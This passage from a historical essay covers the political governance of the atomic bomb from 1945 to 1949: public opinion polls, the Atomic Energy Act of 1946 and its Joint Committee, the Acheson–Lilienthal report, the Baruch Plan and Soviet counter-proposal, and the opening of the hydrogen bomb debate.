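| Shown the bomb's power over an empty area, then hit a city only if Japan still refused to surrender | 13.8% |
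| Bombed two cities, as it did | 53.5% |
| Dropped many more bombs at once, before Japan could surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

In a postwar survey, more people wished the United States had dropped many more bombs than wanted either a demonstration or no bombing. At the Met Lab in July, 72 percent had voted for some kind of demonstration before full use. The groups are hard to compare because the scientists voted during the war, while the public answered knowing that Japan had surrendered. In the same survey, 53 percent believed Japan would have held out for at least six more months without the bomb.

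Americans had less settled views about what to do next. In an October Gallup poll, 71 percent wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb and 17 percent wanted to put it under the United Nations Security Council, yet 65 percent expected other nations to develop bombs. When Gallup asked that month for the most important problem of the coming year, 42 percent named jobs and 2 percent named controlling the atomic bomb. The polls are good evidence that people approved of the bombings, but legislators could learn little from them about how to govern the weapon.

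Canadians, whose government had taken part in the project, approved by 77 percent to 12. Jackson's collection contains no poll of the Japanese.

Americans' approval of the bombings later fell. In five Gallup polls between 1990 and 2005, it ranged from 53 to 59 percent. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports that 56 percent called the bombings justified in 2015 and 34 percent called them unjustified. In a June 2025 survey of 5,044 adults, 35 percent called them justified, 31 percent called them unjustified and a third were unsure.

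Much of the drop since 2015 may come from a change in the survey. The 2025 version offered "Not sure" as an answer, and many people took it online instead of by telephone. Among those who gave an opinion, the share calling the bombings justified fell from about 62 percent to 53. Wording matters in other polls too. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from CISAC, a research center at Stanford, cites a 2015 result of 46 percent approval. In the 2025 survey, half of the men but only a fifth of the women called the bombings justified, and adults under 30 leaned against them by 44 percent to 27.

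Anyone who treats the 1945 polls as consent has to explain why later polls shouldn't count as withdrawing it. One possible answer is that the government acted for the people of 1945, who, unlike their grandchildren, would have suffered through a longer war. However, those people had just won a war and had heard mainly from the officials whose conduct they were judging. Lack of information can't explain all of their approval, though, because a majority still approved in 2005, long after the government released Szilard's petition.

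### The War Department's bill

Unlike the people polled, Congress could change how the program worked, but Groves and the Army stayed in charge until it did. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. According to Garisto (2021) in *December 1945*, a history for the American Physical Society, the bill would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control of all forms of atomic energy. Violating the commission's security rules could have brought ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

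Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge did not. According to Gosling, they had tolerated military control of research during the war but thought that free exchange among scientists should now resume. They also found the penalties especially harsh.

The War Department could no longer stop the scientists from objecting in public. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group formed by Met Lab staff, recruited the law professor Edward Levi to argue against the bill. Scientists wrote to members of Congress, met them in Washington and talked to the press. Groups at the various sites formed a federation that became the Federation of American Scientists. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. It also reported that their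 protests had flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, which began to overhaul the bill.

The scientists had an unusual advantage as lobbyists. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article that called them "awesome creatures indeed to have built the bomb." Few other groups of a few thousand people, most of them new to politics, could have attracted as much attention.

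The scientists had help defeating the bill. Senator Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary maneuver, which gave the opposition time to organize. Several other legislators objected, and Truman withdrew his support. On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement that put a civilian commission in charge. Groves opposed it because he thought it weak on security and wanted the weapons to stay in military custody. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman called for a law "with utmost speed" and a commission able to carry out any international agreement at once. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on June 1, 1946, the House passed it on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1.

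| | May–Johnson bill | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would run the program | A commission of military and civilian experts | Five full-time commissioners, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms |
| The military's role | Seats on the commission | A liaison committee that can appeal to the President, and an officer as head of the weapons division |
| Congress's access | No special committee | A Joint Committee and two reports a year |
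| Heaviest penalty for disclosing secrets | Ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine | Death |

The last row shows how much McMahon's bill changed before it passed. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the original bill as an expression of the Manhattan Project scientists' views. According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge, the first version promised to spread basic scientific information freely. The enacted version provides for "the control of scientific and technical information." Newspaper reports in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped those who wanted stricter rules.

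### Restricted data

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress created a category called *restricted data*. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decides is safe to publish. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because, unlike ordinary military secrets, they are secret before any official classifies them, and they stay secret until someone releases them.

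Suppose a chemist at a university, working with her own money, thinks of a better way to purify plutonium. On a literal reading of the Act, her notes are restricted data as soon as she writes them, even though no official knows they exist. The Act applies to anyone who has such information, "lawfully or unlawfully."

A scientist's notes alone don't make her a criminal. She commits an offense if she passes them on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe they will be used that way. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison in the first case and ten in the second. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if she had meant to injure the country and the jury recommended it. The Attorney General had to approve each prosecution. In some ways these terms were more lenient toward a careless scientist than a general penalty of up to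 ten years for breaking security rules. Still, the scientists had fought a bill with a ten-year maximum and got one that allowed execution. Congress removed the death penalty in 1969, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and the rest of the rule remains in force.

Groves's compartmentalization had rested on wartime orders and contracts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put much of it into permanent law, requiring the FBI to investigate everyone the Atomic Energy Commission hired or allowed to see restricted data. Congress also barred exchanges of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked, unknowingly breaking the Quebec Agreement.

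The Act also allowed secret spending, because Congress could let the Commission account for part of its spending simply by certifying that it had spent the money. Roosevelt's officials had improvised this kind of arrangement, but Congress now knew that it was voting for one.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee this work. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each from the same party. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed." The Committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts. The seven leaders who were briefed in 1944 could do none of these things. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to handle legislation, and says its demands on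 the executive arguably have no equivalent today.

When Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a committee like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the agency's memorandum *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* warned that copying the Joint Committee's powers would be "almost unworkable" because Congress was not supposed to control executive departments. The CIA had an obvious interest in avoiding such a committee, but its complaint would make little sense if the Joint Committee had been a rubber stamp.

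The Committee's main weakness as a representative body was that it shared so little information with everyone else. Its eighteen members made up 3.4 percent of Congress, and only they received the information behind their highly secretive deliberations, so other members had to vote on the Committee's bills largely on trust. Power Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the Committee could reveal or conceal secret testimony at will, and that the Commission used the Committee for protection against the White House. By then the Committee and the Commission had a common interest in the program, and few outsiders knew enough to challenge either.

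### What Congress could still change

The case for ratification is strongest on who ran the program. Congress took it away from the Army over Groves's objections, by recorded votes in both houses. The Act was the first law to explicitly authorize making atomic bombs, and it allowed production only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Scientists whose petition had gone into a secret file in August 1945 helped stop a War Department bill within months. Congress also wrote that any law on the subject would need revision and that a later treaty would override the Act. The treaty provision mattered because the United States was then proposing international control at the United Nations.

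Congress never voted on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not address it. The Act also did not restrict who could order another attack. It let the President direct the Atomic Energy Commission to give the armed forces weapons whenever he thought national defense required it.

Congress could legally have closed Oak Ridge and Hanford, but it could not have restored the situation of 1941. Hiroshima had shown every government that a bomb would work, and Soviet spies had given Moscow much of the other information it needed to build one. By 1946, members of Congress had to consider whether the United States should give up a weapon that the Soviet Union was already trying to build. Many people could reasonably have opposed both starting the project in 1942 and giving up the bomb in 1946.

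Members of Congress also had to judge the wartime secrecy with only the information it had left them. They debated the Act without Szilard's petition or the text of the Quebec Agreement, and the Army had removed what it chose from the published history they were given. But they made the people who kept the secrets answer to a committee with real powers. In 1977 Congress abolished that committee and divided its work among ordinary committees, but it kept the rule on restricted data.

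## The Baruch Plan and the offer of international control

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided that a later treaty would override it, and American diplomats were already proposing one at the United Nations when Congress passed the act. Ten months after Hiroshima, they had offered to give up the country's bombs and put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under *international control*, meaning a body answerable to many states. Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union two years before that offer, when the bomb did not yet exist.

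### Bohr's attempt in 1944

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British told him about the bomb project in London. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, a paper by Aaserud, the director of the Niels Bohr Archive, Bohr had doubted that anyone could build a bomb during the war. He now thought one might be ready within months. He joined the British team, spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, and began to worry about what would follow the war.

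Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long passages from the memoranda he wrote for Roosevelt. He expected any American lead to be temporary, since the project had turned out smaller than people had feared and new research kept making the materials easier to produce. Other countries would then compete in secret. Preventing this would take openness about industry and even military preparations, which no government would accept without a guarantee of its own safety. Bohr thought the allies had their best chance of agreeing to this while they were fighting a common enemy. It would be enough at first to ask each government what it would do if the known possibilities of physics came true, without revealing how to make a bomb.

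Bohr carried the idea to Roosevelt and Churchill through private contacts. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, spoke to Roosevelt and reported that the President was impressed. Churchill saw Bohr on May 16, 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and seems not to have let him finish explaining. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on August 26 and promised to raise his ideas with Churchill. The next month, at Hyde Park, the two leaders rejected the idea and ordered inquiries into Bohr (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined." The two men distrusted Bohr mainly because a Russian physicist, Peter Kapitza, had written to invite him to Moscow. Bohr had shown the letter to the British Secret Service and drafted his refusal with its help.

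Roosevelt's own advisers had little more influence. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the President had apparently negotiated postwar atomic relations with Churchill without the advice of the Americans who had studied the subject. Bush and Conant then proposed an international organization with free access to every atomic laboratory, plant and military facility in the world. According to OSTI, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, so he never saw it. He heard the case for international control from Niels Bohr, whom he had agreed to have investigated.

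In a second memorandum, dated March 24, 1945, Bohr warned that an offer made too late, with preparations for an arms race well advanced, would have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion." Truman made no such offer before using the bomb. At Potsdam in July he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without mentioning that it was atomic.

Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so telling him in 1944 would have done the Allies less harm than Churchill feared. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet program, thinks Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb. Bohr argued for telling him on other grounds, that the Soviet government would at least have heard of the bomb from its allies.

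### Stimson's memorandum

Stimson came to share much of Bohr's view just before he retired. In May 1945 he had called the bomb a master card, but on September 11, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) advised against using it as one. At Potsdam he had discussed with Truman whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. He now thought that demanding political change inside Russia as a condition of cooperation would only cause resentment.

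He expected that the Soviet Union, if left alone, would start a secret and "rather desperate" arms race, and he saw evidence that it might already have done so. He thought it would build a bomb within four to twenty years, but the timing mattered less to him than whether the Soviet government was by then a willing partner. If American diplomats kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," he argued, Soviet distrust would grow and the agreement that both sides might later need would become less likely.

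Stimson proposed that, after talking to the British, the United States should go straight to Moscow with an offer. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and Russia did the same. It would impound the bombs it had if all three agreed that none would use one without the consent of the other two. He acknowledged that this meant gambling on Soviet good faith and that the Russians might get a bomb a little sooner as a result.

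He also insisted that the offer not go through a conference. He thought the Soviet Union would not take seriously a proposal from a group with many small nations, and he wanted to bring in France and China later, and the United Nations last. His plan would have given the Soviet Union a say, but only three governments would have settled the rules for a weapon that threatened everyone.

The cabinet discussed the subject on September 21. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson wrote that he was in "thorough agreement" with Stimson. Bush also favored an agreement, but wanted to reach it through the United Nations. OSTI reports that Truman and Secretary of State James Byrnes liked Bush's approach, and that it appealed to Byrnes because they could put off dealing directly with the Soviets. Byrnes asked Bush and Groves, "What would we do with our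 bombs in the meantime?"

In November, Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King jointly declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union agreed in December to sponsor a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it on January 24, 1946. Its twelve members were the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada. The United States now needed a plan to present to the commission.

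### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, so men from the wartime program had a majority. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among the five, and according to Gosling the ideas were mainly his. The consultants completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) on March 16, and the government published it as a basis for public discussion, at 20 cents a copy. During the war, no one outside the government had been able to read an official paper on nuclear policy before the policy was settled.

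The consultants first considered the usual idea, a treaty outlawing atomic bombs and enforced by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it would fail.

1. The mines, separation plants and reactors that supply a power industry also supply bombs for most of the way. A government that promised not to make bombs could therefore own nearly everything needed to make them.

2. Inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose inside a legal industry, at every stage from ore to weapon. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant separating uranium by gaseous diffusion. They would need to question individuals of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

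3. Able people would not want this work. The inspectors would also fall behind the engineers they were watching, and "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" whose principle one has never heard of.

4. The questioning would offend the countries inspected, while each country's fear that its rivals were cheating would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from national governments altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It would own the separation plants and the large reactors that produced plutonium, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Countries and private firms could still run small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine, and eventually operate power plants under license. Because the Authority would do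 new science as well as policing, it could attract good people and stay ahead of anyone who cheated.

Under a treaty enforced by inspectors, a country's uranium mine might be legal, and someone would have to show that the ore was going into bombs. Under the consultants' plan, any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would break the treaty, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine an "unambiguous danger signal."

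The consultants also considered what would happen if a government seized the Authority's plants on its own soil. The Authority could not defend them, and a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Protection would come from a charter that spread mines, plants and stockpiles evenly among the nations, so that a seizure in one country would warn all the others, which would have similar plants within their own borders. A government that took a plant would still need time to turn its product into weapons. To lengthen that time, the consultants wanted stocks kept small and diluted, or "denatured," so that they would not readily explode.

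Parts of this technical case later proved wrong. Dilution works fairly well for uranium but poorly for plutonium, since physicists later showed that a bomb can use plutonium from ordinary power reactors. The consultants also expected that nobody would achieve large-scale fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so six years later with a hydrogen bomb. That mistake did limited damage to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered both.

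The report was unusually frank about how the American program looked from abroad. The consultants wrote that with Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos all in the United States, other nations had no security except "the security that resides in our own peaceful purposes" or what they could get from secret programs of their own. Bush, Conant and Groves, who had all helped run the wartime program, joined in passing this on to the Secretary of State without objection.

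Acheson's committee was less clear about how long the American lead would last. In its covering letter, the committee proposed disclosing information in stages, with the design of the bomb last, and estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country at most one year out of five. It also stressed that the plan "does not require" the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. The government would decide on a date later, in light of the whole world situation.

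### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him quite sick. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead." He kept the central idea of an international authority and the division between dangerous and safe activities. His changes mostly concerned enforcement and timing.

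The consultants had relied on early warning and left each country free to respond. Baruch wanted the treaty to include penalties, "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible," for possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without a license. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if none of its five permanent members objected. Baruch therefore insisted that the veto should not protect a country that broke this treaty, though he did not challenge it on other subjects. He argued that debate would take too long, because once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

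Baruch also set the order of the steps, which Acheson's committee had left open. Manufacture of bombs would stop, and the United States would dispose of its existing ones, only after the nations had agreed on an adequate control system, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. He gave no date. The whole plan was subject to American "constitutional processes," so the Senate could still refuse.

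In other respects Baruch moved closer to national and business interests. He spoke of "managerial control or ownership" where the consultants had mostly written of ownership, and he wanted little interference with private and corporate arrangements. He also warned, correctly, that the public had overestimated denaturing.

Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the talk of punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to wreck any chance of Russian acceptance. A large country that decided to build bombs in defiance of the world could be stopped only by war, and other powers could go to war over it with or without a Security Council vote. A veto would have mattered more for lesser disputes, such as whether a blocked inspection counted as interference. The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in those disputes, since most members of the United Nations in 1946 were friendly to the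 United States.

Baruch had a reasonable answer. He told the Commission that after the 1920s treaties renouncing war and poison gas, nobody would have faith in another bare renunciation. A country would need "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon. Stalin could have made the same argument against giving up the chance to build one.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days later, on June 19, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing control afterwards (*Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, 1946). The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that states would destroy their bombs within three months of signing, but the text Gromyko later read out starts the three months when the convention takes effect (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First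 Meeting*, 1948). N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* also reports his comments to reporters on the veto.

| Subject | American proposal, June 14, 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 19, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A charter for an international authority | A convention banning the production, storage and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposed of once control and punishments are in operation, with no date | Destroyed within three months of the convention taking effect |
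| New bombs | Production stops at the same late stage | Production becomes illegal when the convention takes effect |
| Mines and dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Inspection | The authority's staff have a right of access | A committee studies methods of control and policing |
| Punishment | International penalties, fixed in advance | Each state passes severe laws of its own within six months |
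| Veto | Cannot protect a violator | Kept "in any circumstances" |
| Scientific and industrial information | Released in stages, mostly after ratification | A committee organizes exchange, including on production methods and raw materials |

The table shows that the two governments agreed on the goal but disagreed about who should take the risk in reaching it. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within months, with no way of knowing whether a secret Soviet project was continuing. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and handed over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where Soviet mines and industry were.

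The Commission supported the American position from the start. According to the Australian cable, Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in support of Baruch's approach on June 19. The Canadian delegate agreed with Baruch about the veto but suggested that the members settle what the authority would do before worrying too much about procedure.

Later in the summer, other delegates pressed Gromyko on how a ban would be enforced. According to a press report headed *Soviet's Proposal*, he pointed to the agreements against poison gas. This was a poor example, because Italy had ratified the gas treaty and still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and the great powers that refrained during the Second World War kept large stocks in case an enemy used gas. Gromyko made a better argument in 1948, when he told the Security Council that governments found treaties worth making even though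 any treaty could be violated. That is true of most agreements, but a country could have violated this one undetected until it destroyed a city.

### Bikini and the votes

On July 1, 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on about 90 empty or captured ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It set off another under water on July 25. The Navy wanted to know whether ships could survive atomic attack. Truman had approved the tests in January, before he appointed Baruch, and had postponed them from May so that members of Congress could attend. The timing was therefore accidental, but Truman could have postponed the tests again and did not. Two Soviet observers were among the foreign guests. A writer in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the explosion had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament.

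In February an American officer had asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave their atoll for the good of mankind, and in March the Navy moved them. They understood that they could return, but radioactive contamination has prevented any lasting resettlement. Nobody at the United Nations represented them. The United States had taken the Marshall Islands from Japan during the war, and the islanders had no practical way to refuse.

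The United Nations talks went on through the autumn without either side giving much ground. On November 13 the Commission resolved to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Baruch wanted a decision before January, when three friendly members would rotate off. In mid-December Gromyko forwarded Baruch's proposed text to the Soviet foreign ministry (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). On December 30 the Commission adopted a report built on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a news story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the report was 85 pages long, and Gromyko had asked again that morning for an early ban on atomic weapons. The report put the ban inside a single treaty covering all forms of control.

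The ten votes for the report had little effect without Soviet support, because the Security Council had to act on it and the Soviet Union had a veto there. Gromyko told the Council in 1947, according to the United Nations record, that the American proposals were one-sided and came from a wish for a monopoly that could not last. That June the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of atomic plants that governments had declared, but it still refused international ownership. The Commission reported in 1948 that it was deadlocked, and Gromyko described the plan as a sort of international trust that American monopolies would run as they saw fit. On June 22, 1948, nine members of the Council voted to approve the majority's plan, but Ukraine voted against it and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

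The General Assembly, where no country had a veto, endorsed the plan that November by 40 votes to 6, but it had no power to put the plan into effect. Soviet delegates kept quoting Acheson's covering letter as proof that the Americans had never meant to stop making bombs. In a later Assembly debate, according to the United Nations record, another delegate protested that they were quoting it out of context.

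### Why the plan failed

Some historians hold that Stalin would have refused any terms. He had a small atomic project by 1943, and on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put a committee under his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash program. Russian archives that opened in the 1990s contain notes by the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, of a January 1946 meeting at which Stalin told him to work on a grand scale and promised whatever he needed. Kurchatov's first reactor started on December 25, 1946, five days before the Commission voted. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, following the negotiations closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable.

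This is strong evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb and did not intend to let the talks delay it. It is weaker evidence that no offer could have changed his mind, because a government that hoped for a treaty but expected the talks to fail would also have gone on building, as the United States did. The crash program came after Hiroshima, when Stalin was reacting to the American monopoly. The best evidence that he would always have refused is that any effective plan required giving foreigners the right to travel and ask questions inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin's government depended on keeping both citizens and outsiders from learning how the country was run.

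Other historians put more of the blame on the American terms. Gregg Herken argued in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that American policy after the war rested on an exaggerated faith in how long the monopoly would last. Much in the documents supports this reading. One of the consultants' criteria was that if a plan collapsed, "any nation such as the United States" would still be secure compared with the others. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it, and Baruch's timetable followed that rule.

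Wanting safety during the transition is different from wanting to keep the monopoly permanently. Barnard and colleagues expected the monopoly to end within five to twenty years regardless, and their plan would have put plants like those at Oak Ridge in other countries, including the Soviet Union. Large numbers of American troops were also leaving Europe while a large Soviet army remained there. Someone who sincerely wanted international control could still have refused to give up the bombs first. The people behind the offer also had different aims. Oppenheimer wanted a working authority, while Byrnes liked the United Nations route because it postponed talks with Moscow.

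Bohr concluded in 1950 that the negotiations had been fruitless because they needed "an atmosphere of greater confidence." Barton Bernstein's 1974 study of American policy similarly found that neither government would take the risks the other required. The order of the steps in the two proposals supports Bernstein's finding. But a lack of trust does not explain why the two governments distrusted each other or who could most easily have restored trust. The United States had hidden the project from the Soviet Union, its wartime ally, for three years and then used the bomb without consulting it. The Soviet Union had spied on the project from early on and was imposing its control on Eastern Europe, in breach of what Roosevelt and Churchill thought it had promised.

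The evidence about Stalin and the evidence about American terms are compatible. Truman's government could accept a refusal of the terms it offered, and Stalin would probably have refused better ones. More recently, the researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe have studied the plan for lessons about controlling AI.

### Whether the offer made the lead legitimate

Americans who defend their country's nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 can point out that their government offered to give it up. The offer was public, the United Nations debated it for two years, and most governments that voted on it approved. No part of the wartime program had gone through such an open process.

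The Baruch Plan resembled an offer from the manager of the apartment building described earlier, whose propane tank stands against the wall shared with the house next door. He proposes to the neighbors that a committee for the whole street control all propane. They must let the committee search their basement at once and promise never to buy a tank. He will remove his own once he is satisfied that the committee works. If they refuse, he will keep his tank.

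The letter is better than silence because the neighbors can now argue about the terms. But the tank is already in place, and the manager is better off than they are if nothing is agreed. If they turn him down, they reject a committee without consenting to the tank. Likewise, the Soviet veto in 1948 did not give the United States a right to decide for the Soviet Union, and the 40 governments that approved a system of control did not thereby approve what the Americans did while waiting for it. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, according to figures its government later declassified.

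A later offer of international control can affect the right to keep the lead, but it can't supply the consent that was missing when Roosevelt started the project. A government with a dangerous advantage has a much better case for keeping it a little longer if it is seriously trying to give it up on terms the other side could accept.

The memoranda of 1944 and 1945 suggest what a more credible offer would have contained. Bohr wanted an offer made before the weapon had shaped everyone's plans. Stimson wanted the United States to stop production and lock up its bombs as part of an initial bargain, which would have been a modest sacrifice when it had about nine. Oak Ridge and Hanford would have remained standing during a one-year pause, so Truman could have resumed production if the talks failed. Soviet observers would have had to see that the plants were idle, since Stalin had no more reason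 to accept an American promise than Truman had to accept a Soviet one. The Soviet government would have had to give something in return, most obviously foreign access to its own plants. Without that access, an agreement would have been only a promise, which the consultants had shown to be worthless.

Such an offer might well have failed too. It would still have been worth making, because to refuse it Stalin would have had to reject mutual inspection after the Americans had already halted their program. His refusal of Baruch's terms is hard to interpret, since a more cooperative government might also have balked at disarming in advance while its rival kept its bombs.

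Truman would have had trouble persuading Americans to accept a pause. Most wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, and in 1946 Congress was tightening the rules on sharing it. He would have had to ask voters to take a risk for the sake of foreigners who had no vote, a few months after many of those voters had learned the bomb existed.

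## Peacetime decisions on the hydrogen bomb, the British bomb and a Swedish bomb

Roosevelt's advisers cited the war with Germany to justify the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. After 1945, governments that wanted nuclear weapons could no longer use that justification. American officials still argued over the hydrogen bomb in secret until a senator talked about it on television. Six British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without telling the rest of the Cabinet. Swedes argued about building their own bomb in newspapers and party meetings for more than ten years, and their government never built one.

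### A weapon the President had not heard of

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in light nuclei, mainly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the weapon's power has no natural upper limit. Manhattan Project physicists had studied the idea since 1942 and called it the Super. Galison and Bernstein (1989) report in *In Any Light* that the Scientific Panel recommended research on the Super in June 1945, the same month it rejected a demonstration of the atomic bomb.

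Truman seems not to have heard of the hydrogen bomb until October 1949, when, according to Air Force Magazine (2015), Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, arranged for him to be told. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found out a week later. The Commission had planned more than a year earlier to have a hydrogen bomb by about 1958, as Senator Brien McMahon, chair of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reminded Truman in a letter in November 1949. If the magazine is right, officials had set a target date for the weapon before the President knew that anyone thought it possible.

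The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the subject urgent. According to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021), Truman was inclined to keep even his knowledge of that test secret until David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, and other advisers talked him out of it. Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller then pushed for an all-out effort on the Super.

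### The advisers' objections

The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. Eight members met on October 29 and 30. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even if the country made a concerted effort. All eight advised against the effort, but they disagreed about what the country should promise.

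Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced." They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide and that the existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built one. They hoped the United States could limit war by example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but they wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

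Acheson's consultants had objected to a bare ban on atomic bombs because a legal power industry could hide a weapons program. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge not to develop the Super avoided that problem, because the Super had no known peaceful use and nobody could be sure of a design without a full test, which other countries would probably detect. McMahon replied that this meant trusting "a mere paper pledge," and that the United States would gain little from detecting a Soviet test if it had already fallen far behind. His second point is a good one, because a country that waited for a test would have given its rival a head start of several years.

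Galison and Bernstein point out that the committee's members had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and never explained why the Soviet bomb should make them oppose it. The majority also failed to answer the minority's implied claim that the United States would need the weapon if the Soviet Union had it.

Part of the military argument was over how many atomic bombs one Super could replace. The destroyed area grows as the two-thirds power of the energy released, so a bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee, estimated that thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super on any real target, and that the materials for one Super would otherwise make about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for the area it destroyed. McMahon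 calculated that the country would need 143 atomic bombs to match a Super that devastated 1,000 square miles, but he conceded that Moscow covered only about 120 square miles and Leningrad 110.

McMahon thought his opponents were inconsistent in calling the hydrogen bomb both uniquely terrible and of little military use. The claims are compatible if the extra explosive power mostly harms people who live around the target. His stronger reply to the moral argument was that he saw no ethical difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that killed as many people. The committee had not objected to building more atomic bombs.

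### Who wanted a public debate

The Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman its own advice on November 9. Commissioners Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, who had written the 1945 report on the bomb, opposed developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to raise the weapon with Moscow through secret diplomatic channels and go ahead if that failed.

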